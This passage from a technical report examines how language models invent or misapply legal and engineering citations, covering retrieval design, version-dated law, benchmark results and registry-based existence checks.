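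The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, found 52 percent of the errors, while a group of two experts and three trained graduate students found 83 percent of those in a separate sample. To get credit, a reviewer had to name the right section, category and type of error, so a model that spotted a faulty sentence but labeled it wrongly received none.

Models were good at detecting text outside a standard's stated scope, and GPT-5.5 found 82 percent of these errors. No model found more than 42 percent of the errors in the strength of an obligation, or more than 26 percent of those in the use of defined terms. The weakness on obligations matters for citations because a model that misses the difference between "should" and "shall" can turn advice into a legal duty, much as the barrister in *Ayinde* turned "may" into "requires".

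GPT-5.6-sol found 34 percent of the errors in the reference lists. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much weaker model that found only 27 percent of errors overall, had the highest figure at 60 percent. It may have been better at this one task, or it may just have flagged reference lists more often, and recall alone can't show which.

Wang and colleagues also built a system that divides the review among several specialized agents and adds simple rule-based scans. With GPT-5.5, it raised recall from 51 to 73 percent. However, their formula for the overall score hardly penalizes false alarms. A hundred wrong flags on one document would lower that document's score by only 7.5 percent, though a person would have to sort through them all to find the dozen or so flags that matter.

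### Documented cases in engineering

As of early December 2026, there is no known case of an engineering board disciplining someone over a code section or standard that an AI invented, and no publicly documented permit application containing one. In June 2025, the Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE) warned that language models produce "non-existent clauses". The warning comes from a list that ChatGPT wrote and the Institution checked, so it does not report an actual incident. When Tara Hoke, general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers, wrote about AI and professional ethics in 2024, she used a hypothetical journal paper as her example and took her case of false citations from a court.

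Invented clauses may actually be less common in engineering than in law. A lawyer can cite a case in a brief without opening it, but an engineer usually needs the formula or value in a clause and will notice that it is missing when they open the code. Serious building failures are also closely investigated, so the lack of any known collapse or fatal fire traced to an invented clause is some evidence that none has occurred. It is much weaker evidence about smaller errors, because the way the profession finds and records mistakes would hide most of them.

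Boards depend heavily on complaints. California's board can investigate on its own initiative or after a complaint, and can punish negligence, incompetence or misrepresentation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 6775*. An engineer who relied on an invented standard could be guilty of any of the three, and the board might record only negligence. In Florida, a man forged his engineer father's signature hundreds of times, and the board's case began when a contractor or agency noticed irregularities in inspection reports and complained, according to ENR's *Florida Board*. A wrong clause copied into one set of calculations would be much harder to notice.

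The published decisions also tend to leave out the cause of an error. The Maryland Department of Labor's *Disciplinary Actions* describes cases in a few words, such as a failure to meet training requirements or work done on a lapsed license. In one *Final Order*, the Florida Board of Professional Engineers fined an engineer $1,000 and restricted his practice because he had sealed "materially deficient" fire alarm designs for a condominium. The order does not explain how the deficiencies arose. Nothing suggests AI was involved, but a summary like this would not have shown it if it had been.

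Plan review, in which city staff compare drawings with the code before issuing a permit, catches errors. ICC (2025) noted in a webinar that applicants may have to submit plans three or more times to fix violations. But the reviewer wants a compliant design and, once the applicant corrects the drawing, has little reason to ask where a wrong number came from. If the number is right and only the cited section is invented, the reviewer may not comment.

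Cities are now automating part of this work. Route Fifty's *Cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* (2026) reports that a US housing law enacted in July 2026 provides $200 million a year for local efforts to speed up permits, and that some city officials want to leave final decisions to people. In Seattle's trial of CivCheck, the software found 87 percent of the errors that staff had found when screening applications. This figure excludes any errors that staff missed. The trial covered only smaller homes and 101 checks that the participants thought a computer could handle.

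Such software can contain a misread rule. In *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*, Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn Singapore's building regulations into outlines of checking programs, because general models tend to generate incorrect or hallucinated rules. An error that remained in the finished program would affect every plan it checked. The models in the Colombian test often chose the same wrong answer, so an applicant and a city that relied on similar models might misread a clause in the same way.

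Site inspections mostly catch departures from the approved drawings. An inspector who measures the cover over the steel before the concrete goes in will normally compare it with the drawing. If the drawing wrongly calls for 25 mm and the builder leaves 25 mm, the work passes. The beam will probably carry its load for years before the steel rusts, and by then nobody is likely to ask how the engineer used Table 8.2.1. Tests catch more when the error affects something they measure directly, such as the pressure a pipe can hold.

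CROSS, a reporting system for structural and fire safety, is the closest thing engineers have to a public record of such errors. *What we're learning from CROSS* (Livesey, 2025) describes it as confidential, with reports published anonymously so that others can learn from them. Reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports can't show how common a problem is. In one case, a user of structural design software reported finding wrong data for a steel section in the program's database (CROSS, 2026). No AI was involved, but the danger is similar because engineers rarely question a value from a source they trust.

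## Giving the model the official text

Developers of legal and technical assistants usually try to prevent false citations with retrieval, so that the model relies less on memory. According to Demir, vendors have marketed some such legal research tools as hallucination-free. The accuracy of that label depends a good deal on what happens before the model starts writing.

### From collection to citation

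A retrieval system can find only what its developer has collected. Suppose a developer loads OSHA's regulations into an assistant for safety managers but does not buy the helmet standard, Z89.1. When a manager asks what impact a helmet must withstand, the search finds the regulation that names the standard, but the model has to supply the test requirement from memory.

The collection can also contain false text. After Judge Castel attached the invented *Varghese* opinion to his order in *Mata*, Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the opinion in full and linked its citations, according to UNC Law Library. Within days they replaced the text with an image. By June 5, 2026, Lexis had put a warning on 889 decisions that discuss suspected AI fabrications, and Westlaw on 797. An assistant that searches these decisions but ignores the warnings can retrieve an invented case from a genuine judgment.

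Next, software cuts the documents into chunks, because search programs and models can process only a limited amount of text at once. A cut at a fixed number of words can separate a rule from its exception. For example, a question about a truck driver's death may bring up OSHA's requirement to report a death without the exemption for most highway accidents. Definitions are even more likely to be separated from the rules that use them, since a statute usually defines a term once, perhaps a hundred pages earlier. A table can lose its column headings or a footnote, such as one that adds 5 mm of cover for weak concrete.

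Cutting at section boundaries avoids some of this, but a whole section can still be meaningless by itself. Section 116 of Thailand's Bankruptcy Act used to say that "the two preceding sections" did not affect the rights of buyers in good faith. A chunk with only that sentence doesn't show what the two sections are about.

The search itself works in one of two main ways. Keyword search scores each chunk by the words it shares with the question. In a common formula, BM25, each shared word adds

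IDF × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L/A))

to the score. Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the chunk, L is the chunk's length and A the average length, while k and b are constants, usually between 1.2 and 2 for k and 0.75 for b. IDF, the inverse document frequency, measures how rare the word is. For a word found in n of N chunks, it is log(N/(n + 1)). If a building code has 10,000 chunks and "handrail" occurs in 49 of them, its IDF is 5.3. If "shall" occurs in 8,000, its IDF is 0.22, so a match on "handrail" counts about 24 times as much. This is a good way to find the right subject. But the words that often decide a legal question, such as "shall", "not" and "unless", are common and barely affect which passage comes up.

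In semantic search, a neural network turns the question and each chunk of text into lists of numbers called embeddings, and the program returns the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Semantic search can match "stair railing" to "handrail" without a shared keyword. The network may also give two cities' versions of a rule nearly identical embeddings, because both cover the same subject.

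*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models and Evaluating Retrieval Methods for Improved Question Answering* (Aqib, Hamza and colleagues, 2025) compared six search methods on the National Building Code of Canada, using 1,436 questions paired with the passages that answer them. Elasticsearch, a keyword search engine that ranks with BM25, was the most robust. The researchers had derived the questions from the code itself, which probably favored keyword search because such questions tend to repeat its vocabulary. A builder who asks about a "railing" might get worse results if the code uses a different word. The researchers also scored each result by how closely its language resembled the reference passage, so a neighboring clause with the right subject but the wrong dimension could score well.

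Neither kind of search follows cross-references. If a bankruptcy court has revoked a sale, a question about that sale resembles section 114 of the Thai act, which gives the ground for revoking it, much more than section 116, which could protect the buyer. The search may therefore miss section 116. Developers can store links between provisions, or let the model search again for each section that a passage mentions.

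The program then ranks the results and passes on only the top few, often ten or fewer. Old, new and local versions of the same section get almost the same score, and together they can push a needed definition off the list. The score also doesn't reflect legal force, so OSHA's outdated web page on the three-employee rule could rank above the current regulation because its wording is closer to the question.

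In the last two steps, the model writes an answer and the system attaches citations. The model may still rely on prior knowledge over the supplied text, which Demir notes can happen even when it is checking a claim against that text. Some systems let the model write the citation, while others have software copy the section number from the chunk's record. Copying the number prevents the model from inventing one, but it can't ensure that the section supports the sentence. Links can also be wrong. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis have occasionally linked an invented case to the real case at the same volume and page.

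### Selecting the text in force

Answering a question about a past event often requires a text that is no longer law. The Thai benchmark *NitiBench+* includes an audit of 156,650 decisions by four Thai courts, and just over half of them cite law that has since changed. The share is 67 percent for the Supreme Court. Law can also change after a product is finished. The same team's earlier benchmark used statutes from 2024, and two years later 2.3 percent of the citations in its main part were out of date.

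A filter can select the right version of a section so that the model doesn't have to. The developer stores every version as a separate record, with the dates when it started and stopped applying. Each question comes with a relevant date, and the filter removes all records that did not apply on that date before the model sees any results. In *NitiBench+*, the collection holds 394,943 dated texts of 106,041 sections, and the relevant date is the day of the court's decision.

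For OSHA's reporting rule, a filter by effective date would return the old version, with its three-employee threshold, for an accident on December 30, 2014, and the version that replaced it for an accident on January 2, 2015.

Someone still has to decide which date's version of the law applies. It may be the date of the accident or the contract, which is usually not the date the adviser asks the question. The date of the ruling can also be wrong. Some of the Thai cases rest on law that had already been repealed when the court decided them, presumably because the events predated the repeal.

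Technical standards need another step because the filter has to find the regulation in force first, and then the editions that the regulation adopts. A filter that looked only at publication dates would return the 2014 edition of the helmet standard, which OSHA's rule does not list.

The researchers measured the effect of using the wrong version of a statute on 1,670 cases from 17 areas of Thai law. In one case, a woman had died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The Supreme Court refused in 2014 because the relevant section did not list siblings among the heirs, but a 2015 amendment added them. A model given the current text awards the sister the money and cites the correct section.

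Thirteen open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered each case twice, once using the correct sections as they stood at the time and once using the same sections as they stand today. A panel of three AI judges graded the answers from 0 to 10 on the scale Thai bar examiners use. Using today's text lowered the average score by 0.25 points where the law had been amended and by 0.79 where it had been repealed. Where the law had not changed, the scores differed by 0.01.

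The figure of 0.25 combines two groups of cases. In 331 cases the amendment had changed only the wording, and using today's text caused no loss. For instance, the rule on dividing property after a divorce now refers to "each spouse" instead of the man and the woman, but the shares are still equal. In the other 428 cases the amendment had changed the rule at issue, and the loss was 0.45. For example, in 1999 the legislature replaced "the two preceding sections" with "Section 115" in section 116 of the Bankruptcy Act, which ended the protection for buyers whose purchase was revoked under section 114.

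A program that compares two versions can't reliably tell these groups apart by how much of the text differs. The researchers measured the difference as

d = 1 − (three-character sequences in both texts) / (three-character sequences in either text)

so that identical texts score 0 and texts with nothing in common score 1. Changes of wording cost almost nothing whether d was large or small. Changes of the rule cost 0.21 points when d was below the median and 0.54 when it was above.

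A check of section numbers would miss nearly all of this. In cases with a changed rule, the match between the model's citations and the court's (an F1 score from 0 to 1) changed by only 0.04. The verdict seldom changed either. For repealed law, the models agreed with the court in 58.4 percent of answers with the old text and 53.9 percent without it, so most of the loss was in the reasoning.

The average loss of 0.79 points for repealed law comes partly from having no text at all, since a repealed section has no current version to show the model. Both averages also include some very weak models. Muse Glimmer 30B, the strongest of the 13, lost 1.35 points on repealed law, while OpenThai 2.0 Legal, one of the weakest, lost 0.27. The researchers conclude that better models lose more because they base more of their answers on the text they receive. They did not run this experiment on the leading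 proprietary models, which may have memorized some of the old law.

Few other tests could detect the problem. None of the 53 legal benchmarks the team examined grades whether the model used the right version. One of them, *SearchFireSafety* (Chae and colleagues, 2026), covers South Korean fire-safety law. Its reference answers cite sections of statutes, and the paper gives the date of its legal text, but the questions are undated and the answers do not identify a version. A model could score well and still give the wrong rule for a building approved under an earlier text.

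### What a search tool adds

The team then tested 33 models on 500 unpublished cases in three ways: from memory, with a search tool limited to the law in force, and with the sections the court had relied on. The table shows the scores of six of the models.

| Model | From memory | With search | With the court's sections | Searches per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.40 | 7.78 | 8.04 | 8.6 |
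| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.90 | 7.28 | 7.69 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.79 | 6.39 | 6.38 | 17.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.49 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.17 | 0.96 | 2.57 | 0 |
| OpenThai 2.0 Legal | 1.18 | 0.87 | 1.92 | 0 |

With search, 27 models gained between 0.21 and 2.60 points, and six lost between 0.08 and 0.31. Four of those six never searched, and a fifth searched in about one case in three. The sixth, Pathumma 8B, searched 2.8 times per case but could not use the results. A product that always searches before the model answers would prevent missed searches, but it would not help a model that cannot use the results.

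OpenThai 2.0 Legal shows that legal training can make a model worse at looking up the official text. The model it was built from searched 2.9 times per case and scored 1.45 with the search tool. After further training on Thai legal text, it made no searches and scored 0.87. Its score from memory hardly changed, so the training had not improved its recall of the law either. A firm that buys a "legal" model would do well to check in the logs that it searches.

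Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score with search, but it led Gemini 4 Carbon by only 0.10 points, and each model answered every case just once. Claude models also helped select the cases and extract the questions, and one of the three judges was a Claude model. Any resulting bias is limited because the other judges came from Google and OpenAI, the reference answers are copied from the rulings, and people reviewed every item. Still, the order at the top is uncertain. Price may matter more to a small firm, and GPT-6.1 Sol cost about 13 cents per case, roughly a ninth of the price of Claude Fable 5.1.

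Search has limits even with a good collection. In the experiment with the 13 open-weight models, the index of current law found the court's sections 40 percent of the time, and the index filtered by date found them 48 percent of the time. Even when given the court's sections, the proprietary models reached the court's verdict in only 72 to 92 percent of their answers, depending on the model. Tax was among the three lowest-scoring areas with search.

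### Invented provisions and unsupported claims

Retrieval removes most invented provisions when the model uses it. In *NitiBench+*, all 13 proprietary models invented Thai sections at or near a zero rate when they could search. The clearest case is GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, which invented 11.1 percent of the sections it cited from memory. Small models that rarely or never searched still invented sections, Qwen3-8B at a rate of 19.2 percent and OpenThai 2.0 Legal at 19.4 percent.

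The strongest models invented almost no citations even without the official text. From memory, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none, and Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni invented 53 percent. About four-fifths of all the invented citations named a law that does not exist, rather than a wrong number within a real code. Most of these came from two Nemotron models, so the proportion may not be typical.

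A model can cite a real section that is the wrong one for the question. With search, the court had relied on between 36 and 61 percent of the sections that each proprietary model cited. The others are not all mistakes, because a model may cite related law that the court didn't need to mention. Extra citations did little harm to the score, but a professional who signs the answer has to read them all.

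*HalluHard* measures the two kinds of error separately, though only for questions about research papers. A reference fails if the cited source does not exist or its details are wrong, and the content fails if the source does not support the claim.

| Model | False references, no search | False references, web search | Unsupported content, no search | Unsupported content, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
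| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 6.4% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 7.0% | 83.9% | 29.5% |

Web search removed about four-fifths of the false references from both models. It removed 65 percent of the unsupported content from Claude's answers but only 30 percent from GPT-5.2's. Search was less effective against unsupported content partly because the models could confirm a paper's title and authors from a search result but often could not open the PDF that contained the details. Many courts and standards bodies also publish PDFs, so a similar problem could arise with law.

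Search helped less on the benchmark's legal questions, for which only a combined rate is available. With search, Claude's rate fell from 44.8 to 33.0 percent of claims. GPT-5.2's rose from 33.5 to 35.6 percent, which could be chance with at most 1,500 claims per model. These models are about a year old, and the grading was automatic. In a trial on ten answers about research papers, the grader agreed with human annotators on 88 percent of judgments about content, so some of the counted errors may not be real. Even so, open web search is clearly a weaker safeguard than a complete collection of statutes.

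Long conversations add a further problem because the model's earlier answers become part of its input. Between 3 and 20 percent of the false references in a first answer reappeared later in the same conversation. An adviser who spots a false citation may therefore be better off starting a new conversation than asking the model to continue.

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* tested three older models on 21 essay questions, with and without the relevant articles of law. A legally trained researcher picked out the articles by hand, so the search step was in effect perfect. Both sets of prompts included sample answers to other questions.

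| Model | False mentions, no articles | False mentions, articles supplied | Exam score, no articles | Exam score, articles supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 30.8% | 22.8% | 29.4 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o | 11.5% | 10.2% | 16.8 | 17.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 17.6% | 5.1% | 30.4 | 37.1 |

The combined rate of false mentions of laws and precedents fell from 24 to 15 percent. Some of the remaining errors probably involve precedents, which the supplied articles did not include and which the models got wrong far more often than statutes. A system that retrieves only legislation leaves the model to recall court decisions from memory. Exam scores barely changed for two of the three models. Expert graders criticized how answers applied the law to the facts about as often with the articles (10 of 36 commented answers) as without them (10 of 32).

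Outdated text is the one error that retrieval can make worse. A model with no search tool may remember an old rule that happens to fit an old case, but a system that holds only current law will replace that rule with the current one, which is wrong for the case. A collection that keeps superseded pages without dates, as OSHA's website does, can cause the opposite error, in which an old rule is applied to a current case. In the Thai tests, searching by date restored part of the loss (0.11 points on amended law and 0.47 on repealed law), but it did not help models that did not search.

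### Commercial legal research tools

The best-known test of commercial products, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), found hallucinations in 17 to 33 percent of queries, depending on the tool. UNC Law Library and Demir both repeat that figure in 2026, but it is now mainly of historical interest. The current products are Lexis+ with Protégé and Westlaw with CoCounsel, according to the New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts*, and the underlying models have improved a great deal since the study. The rate also counts invented authorities together with real ones that the tools described wrongly.

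HalluHard took most of its legal questions from that study, so it offers a rough comparison. Its rates of 33.0 and 35.6 percent with web search are no better than the older figures for commercial tools. But HalluHard's rates count individual claims instead of whole queries, and they come from general models that searched the open web, not a legal database, so we can't tell from them whether today's commercial tools have improved.

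Court filings provide examples but no rates. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *The Growing Misuse of Gen AI in Federal Court* lists several. In *Gonzalez v. Texas Taxpayers and Research Association* (January 2025), a brief contained invented cases, and the lawyer admitted to preparing it with what he or she called "Lexis Nexis's AI citation generator". In *Gauthier v. Goodyear* (November 2024), a lawyer wrote the brief with another AI tool and then ran it through a Lexis tool, which failed to flag the invented cases. These accounts come from lawyers explaining a mistake to a judge and may not accurately describe which tool did what.

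The most recent case is *Mercante v. Tarzia*, a libel and slander suit before Judge Margo Brodie in the Eastern District of New York, according to the docket on PacerMonitor. Demir reports that in an order of October 2, 2026, the court reviewed filings whose author had admitted taking propositions (the statements of law that citations are supposed to support) from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

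## Checking that a cited provision exists

Retrieval reduces the number of invented provisions, but many drafts come from models that did not search or that searched an incomplete collection. An existence check works on all of these drafts because it needs only the citation and a registry. It requires no legal judgment, so a program can run it on every citation in a long document.

### The steps of the check

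1. Extract the citations. The program looks for patterns such as a number, the letters "CFR" and another number. Loose references like "OSHA's reporting rule" escape it.
2. Normalize them. "29 C.F.R. § 1904.39(a)(1)" and "section 1904.39(a)(1) of title 29" become the same record, with separate fields for the jurisdiction, the authority, the provision and any name or heading in the draft.
3. Choose a registry that covers this kind of authority on the relevant date.
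4. Look up the authority, then the provision, then whether the provision was in force on that date.
5. Return a result. "Found" means that every lookup succeeded. "Not found" means that one failed in a registry that is complete for that authority and date. In all other cases the result is "cannot decide".

A checker without a "cannot decide" result has to label every citation its registry doesn't cover as either invented or real, and either label will sometimes be wrong.

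The table runs the workplace-safety citations from the opening section through these steps, for an accident in 2026.

| Citation and claim | What the lookup finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29 CFR 1904.39(a)(1): death, eight hours (correct) | The paragraph on deaths | Found |
| 29 CFR 5904.39: death, eight hours | No part 5904 | Not found |
| 29 CFR 1904.52: death, eight hours | Part 1904, but no such section | Not found |
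| 29 CFR 1904.40, "Reporting fatalities" | The section, under another heading | Found, unless the program compares headings |
| 29 CFR 1904.39(a)(2): death, eight hours | The paragraph on hospitalizations, amputations and eye loss | Found |
| 29 CFR 1904.39(a)(1), with an altered quotation | The paragraph on deaths | Found |
| 29 CFR 1904.39(a)(1): death, 24 hours | The paragraph on deaths | Found |
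| 29 CFR 1904.39(a): three hospitalized employees, eight hours | The paragraph in its current wording | Found |
| 29 CFR 1904.39(a)(1), for a private factory in California | The paragraph on deaths | Found |
| 29 U.S.C. § 657(c)(2): death, eight hours | The statute's paragraph on records and reports | Found |

Seven of the nine false citations pass, or six if the program compares headings, and the program returns the same result for them as for the correct citation.

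The date lookup does not catch the old three-employee rule, because OSHA changed the wording but kept the section number. It would catch a renumbering, such as the 2002 rewrite that moved OSHA's reporting rule from section 1904.8 to 1904.39. A lookup of 1904.39 for a 1998 accident would find nothing.

*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* recommends checking every cited article number against the official text before the user sees the answer. Alrajeh expects this to turn nearly all the false citations in the benchmark into warnings, but a lookup alone would miss most of them, because the models mostly cited Saudi articles that are in force. It would flag only the repealed Article 32 and numbers above 43. Alrajeh's scoring program caught the others because it had the right answer to each question, which a compliance officer does not have. The index published with the benchmark lists the subject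 of each Saudi article in Arabic and English. If a program displayed that subject next to the claim, a reader could see that an article cited for breach notification is about something else.

### Registries for laws and court decisions

No single registry covers everything that a professional might cite.

| Registry | What it holds | Dated versions | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCFR | US federal regulations | From January 2017 | State rules, text of adopted standards |
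| U.S. Code, House of Representatives site | General and permanent federal statutes | Past editions from 1994 | Temporary laws, provisions outside the Code |
| legislation.gov.uk | UK statutes and statutory instruments | From 1991 at the earliest | Recent amendments not yet entered, many older instruments only as first made |
| EUR-Lex | EU treaties, legislation and case law | Consolidated texts by date | Most national law |
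| CourtListener | US court opinions | Not applicable | Many unpublished and trial-court rulings |
| CanLII | Canadian decisions and legislation | For legislation | Many older decisions |

To check a federal regulation as it stood before 2017, a checker has to use the annual editions of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the Government Publishing Office has online from 1996. The consolidated texts on EUR-Lex are convenient for checking but have no legal force, so disputes over wording have to be settled using the Official Journal. The text of American state law is sometimes on a private publisher's site. According to the Congressional Research Service, LexisNexis had the exclusive right to publish Georgia's official annotated code and had to put an unannotated version online for free.

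Checking a court decision requires comparing the case name as well as the volume and page numbers, because an invented case often has the numbers of a real one. A decision missing from CourtListener may still be real. CanLII gives programs the names and citations of decisions but not their full text, so a program can use it to check that a decision exists but not whether it supports the claim it is cited for.

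### Standards: the title but not the clause

Standards bodies publish catalogues listing each document's number, title and edition, but they sell the document itself. A program can therefore use a catalogue to confirm that ANSI/ISEA Z89.1-2014 exists, but usually cannot confirm that the standard has a particular clause. If a draft cites a clause of Z89.1, the program should return "cannot decide" until someone opens the text.

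The catalogue also can't show which edition is law. Reed Smith's *When Standards Become Law, Fair Use Kicks In* gives the example of a city building code that requires steel pipe piles to comply with ASTM A252, a standard from the American Society for Testing and Materials. To check a citation to A252, a program needs the catalogue for the title, the city's code for the adopted edition, and the standard for the clause. For federal workplace rules, OSHA's list of adopted documents gives the adopted edition. The 2014 helmet standard, for example, is in the catalogue but not in OSHA's head-protection rule.

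Some publishers offer free, read-only access to their standards online. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which writes fire and electrical codes, does this and charges for printing and downloads, according to the Congressional Research Service. An engineer can confirm one clause this way, but checking 200 citations by hand would take a long time. A program may be unable to read the pages, or may breach the site's terms by reading them.

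### The dispute over publishing standards that are law

A full-text registry of adopted standards would solve much of this problem, but the standards bodies claim copyright in the texts. In 2013, several of them sued Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that had put thousands of standards online. The trial court found infringement, but in 2018 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., sent the case back for the trial court to reconsider fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The trial court then found fair use for 184 of 217 standards, including all those incorporated into law word for word. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit upheld that decision and ruled that non-commercial publication of standards, as incorporated into law, is fair use.

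That left open whether a business could do the same. UpCodes, a for-profit company, publishes building codes and the standards they adopt, and sells extra features such as AI tools. ASTM sued over ten standards incorporated into the 2018 International Building Code, which Philadelphia and other places have adopted as law. On April 7, 2026, the Third Circuit Court of Appeals refused to block publication while the case continues, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *American Society for Testing and Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2025), since updated.

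The U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) gives the court's reasons. The court considered ASTM's and UpCodes's purposes different because ASTM writes standards to set good industry practice, while UpCodes publishes them to tell people what the law requires. UpCodes could copy whole standards because the building code adopts them whole, and even the non-mandatory parts may be needed to understand the rest. The evidence of harm to ASTM's sales was unclear. ASTM had updated nine of the ten standards, but UpCodes still displayed the editions in the 2018 code because it replaces a text only when a newer one becomes law. This makes its collection more useful for checking a legal requirement than a catalogue of the latest editions.

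The ruling is preliminary and not binding in most of the country. Earlier appeals courts disagreed about whether a standard keeps its copyright once it becomes law. In another case against UpCodes, over NFPA's standards, a trial judge called the company's use at most "minimally transformative" and would have left fair use to a trial, but the parties settled. A firm that sells a citation checker is closer to UpCodes than to the nonprofit, so it has less settled law to rely on. Gesmer and Updegrove (2026) worry in *IBR and Fair Use* that the courts have underestimated the threat to the relationship between standards bodies and the governments that use their work, and they want Congress to act.

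Under the Pro Codes Act, a bill before Congress, a standard would keep its copyright after becoming law if its publisher put the adopted text online, free for anyone to read. Publishers could require an account and would not have to allow printing or downloading. In July 2024 the House voted 248 to 127 for an earlier version, two votes short of the two-thirds needed under the procedure used, according to congress.wiki's *Pro Codes Act*. The current House bill dates from June 2025 and the Senate bill from March 2026. The House Judiciary Committee held a hearing in April, where the House sponsor, Representative Darrell Issa, said the bill would move forward with a substitute text, according to ARL's *Library Copyright Alliance Testifies Against Pro Codes Act*. The Senate bill was still in committee at the start of September 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Pro Codes Act of 2026* (2026).

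Standards bodies disagree about the Pro Codes Act. NFPA and the International Code Council support the bill because it protects their copyright. ASME opposes it because free posting would cost standards bodies the revenue that pays for their work, according to IPWatchdog's *As ‘Pro Codes Act’ is Reintroduced, Opponents Warn of Threats to Standards* (2026). Library and public-access groups object to the copyright instead. The most important objection for automated checks comes from Wayne Brough of the R Street Institute, a think tank, who says that read-only portals do not work with machine-readable systems that could make compliance cheaper. If the bill passed, an engineer could look up a clause for free, but a program might still have to return "cannot decide". The Congressional Research Service points out that fair use would remain a defense, so the bill would not necessarily end the litigation.

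### The Ukrainian citation graph

An incomplete registry can make a good model look unreliable. In the Ukrainian study, Ovcharov used a registry built from court decisions instead of the laws themselves. A program extracted every statute citation from the decisions it had collected and stored them as a citation graph, a network that links each decision to the provisions it cites. A provision counted as real if at least one decision in the graph cited it. The score for an answer, called citation grounding, was

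CG = (statute citations in the answer that appear in the graph) / (all statute citations in the answer)

An answer with five citations, four of them in the graph, scores 0.8. The fifth citation lowers the score because it is not in the graph, but it is not necessarily false.

Four models each answered 100 questions from seven areas of Ukrainian law. Ovcharov scored the 400 answers against two versions of the graph. The sparse one, from May 2026, had about 467,000 citation records from roughly 33,000 decisions. The dense one, drawn from the same national register ten weeks later, had 331 million records from 58 million decisions.

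| Model | Average CG, sparse | Average CG, dense | Citations found, sparse | Citations found, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.855 | 0.997 | 354 of 483 | 482 of 483 |
| Mistral Pixtral Large | 0.823 | 0.998 | 334 of 424 | 423 of 424 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.822 | 0.999 | 299 of 386 | 385 of 386 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 0.791 | 0.989 | 281 of 361 | 360 of 361 |

Between 15 and 21 percent of the citations seemed to be false when checked against the sparse graph, but only 0.1 to 1.1 percent did when the same text was checked against the dense graph. The higher range had looked believable partly because it was close to the published error rates of American legal research tools.

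The sparse graph lacked whole groups of related articles. LEX Chat, the retrieval service that Ovcharov tested separately, answered a question on customs violations by citing Articles 461 to 466 of the Customs Code, the six articles on liability for customs offenses. None of them was in the graph, so the answer scored zero. The graph also lacked several articles on war crimes, although Ukrainian courts have used them often since 2022.

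A simple formula explains most of the difference. Suppose a program has collected a share p of all citation records, chosen at random, and courts have cited a provision k times. The chance that the provision appears in the graph is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The sparse graph had about 0.14 percent as many records as the dense one. If those records were a random sample, a provision that courts had cited 1,000 times would have a 75 percent chance of appearing, and one cited 100 times would have a 13 percent chance. The score therefore depends on how often courts cite a provision, which has little to do with whether it exists. Real collections are not random samples, since programs tend to gather decisions court by court or year by year, but Ovcharov still predicted the models' scores on the sparse graph with an average error of 0.018 using this formula and the number of records.

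Ovcharov also calculated that all four models came within 0.05 of their final scores when the graph held about 9.6 million records, and within 0.02 at about 54 million. The sparse graph had only about a twentieth of the records needed even for the 0.05 target. These numbers apply only to this collection, and Ovcharov expects gaps to matter more in countries where lawyers mainly cite court decisions, because collections of decisions are less complete than collections of statutes.

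### Why a better registry stops ranking the models

Ovcharov repeatedly resampled the 100 questions to see how much the scores could vary by chance, and found no reliable difference between any two models at any graph size. Haiku's first place in the sparse graph and Nova Pro's in the dense one are therefore weak evidence that either model is better than the others.

Each model had exactly one citation that was missing from the dense graph. Nova Lite's lower average seems to come from how the score treats answers with few citations. It cited a statute in 91 answers, and a single score of zero among them would lower its average by 0.011, which is the whole gap between its score and 1. The missing citation was therefore probably the only citation in its answer. The sparse scores have a similar weakness. Haiku had the best average per answer, but 27 percent of its individual citations failed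 the check against the sparse graph, a higher share than for any other model.

When the registry is nearly complete, almost every citation passes, so the models' scores differ little. A much larger set of questions might reveal small differences in how often models invent article numbers, but it would not show which model is better at choosing the right article, because a real but irrelevant citation gets the same score as a correct one.

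Ovcharov proposes two further measures for that purpose. The first is whether courts cited the provision in similar cases, and the second is whether it was in force on the relevant date. In the combined score, an invented provision gets zero, and a real one gets half a point for each test it passes. Ovcharov did not compute either measure in the study. The first would also be imperfect, since a lawyer may have good reason to cite a provision that nobody has used in a similar case.

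LEX Chat scored a perfect 1.000 in the dense graph, mostly because it searches the same court decisions from which the graph was built. A firm should also be cautious when a vendor checks its assistant's citations against the assistant's own collection, because citations to any outdated or false text in that collection will pass the check.

### What a missing provision can mean

The sparse graph flagged 54 of LEX Chat's citations. Ovcharov looked them up in a separate registry of legislation and found that all 54 were to real articles. This result provides no evidence that the check can detect invented articles, although an earlier version of the paper cited it as a sign that the check was conservative and missed nothing.

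The dense graph's four flags were more informative:

| Flagged article | What the legislation registry shows | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Housing Code, Article 393 | The code ends at Article 193 | Fabrication |
| Civil Code, Article 1522 | The code ends at Article 1308 | Fabrication |
| Labour Code, Article 210 | In force | No collected decision cites it |
| Labour Code, Article 261 | Absent from every edition, though the code runs to Article 265 | Repeal, a gap in the registry or fabrication |

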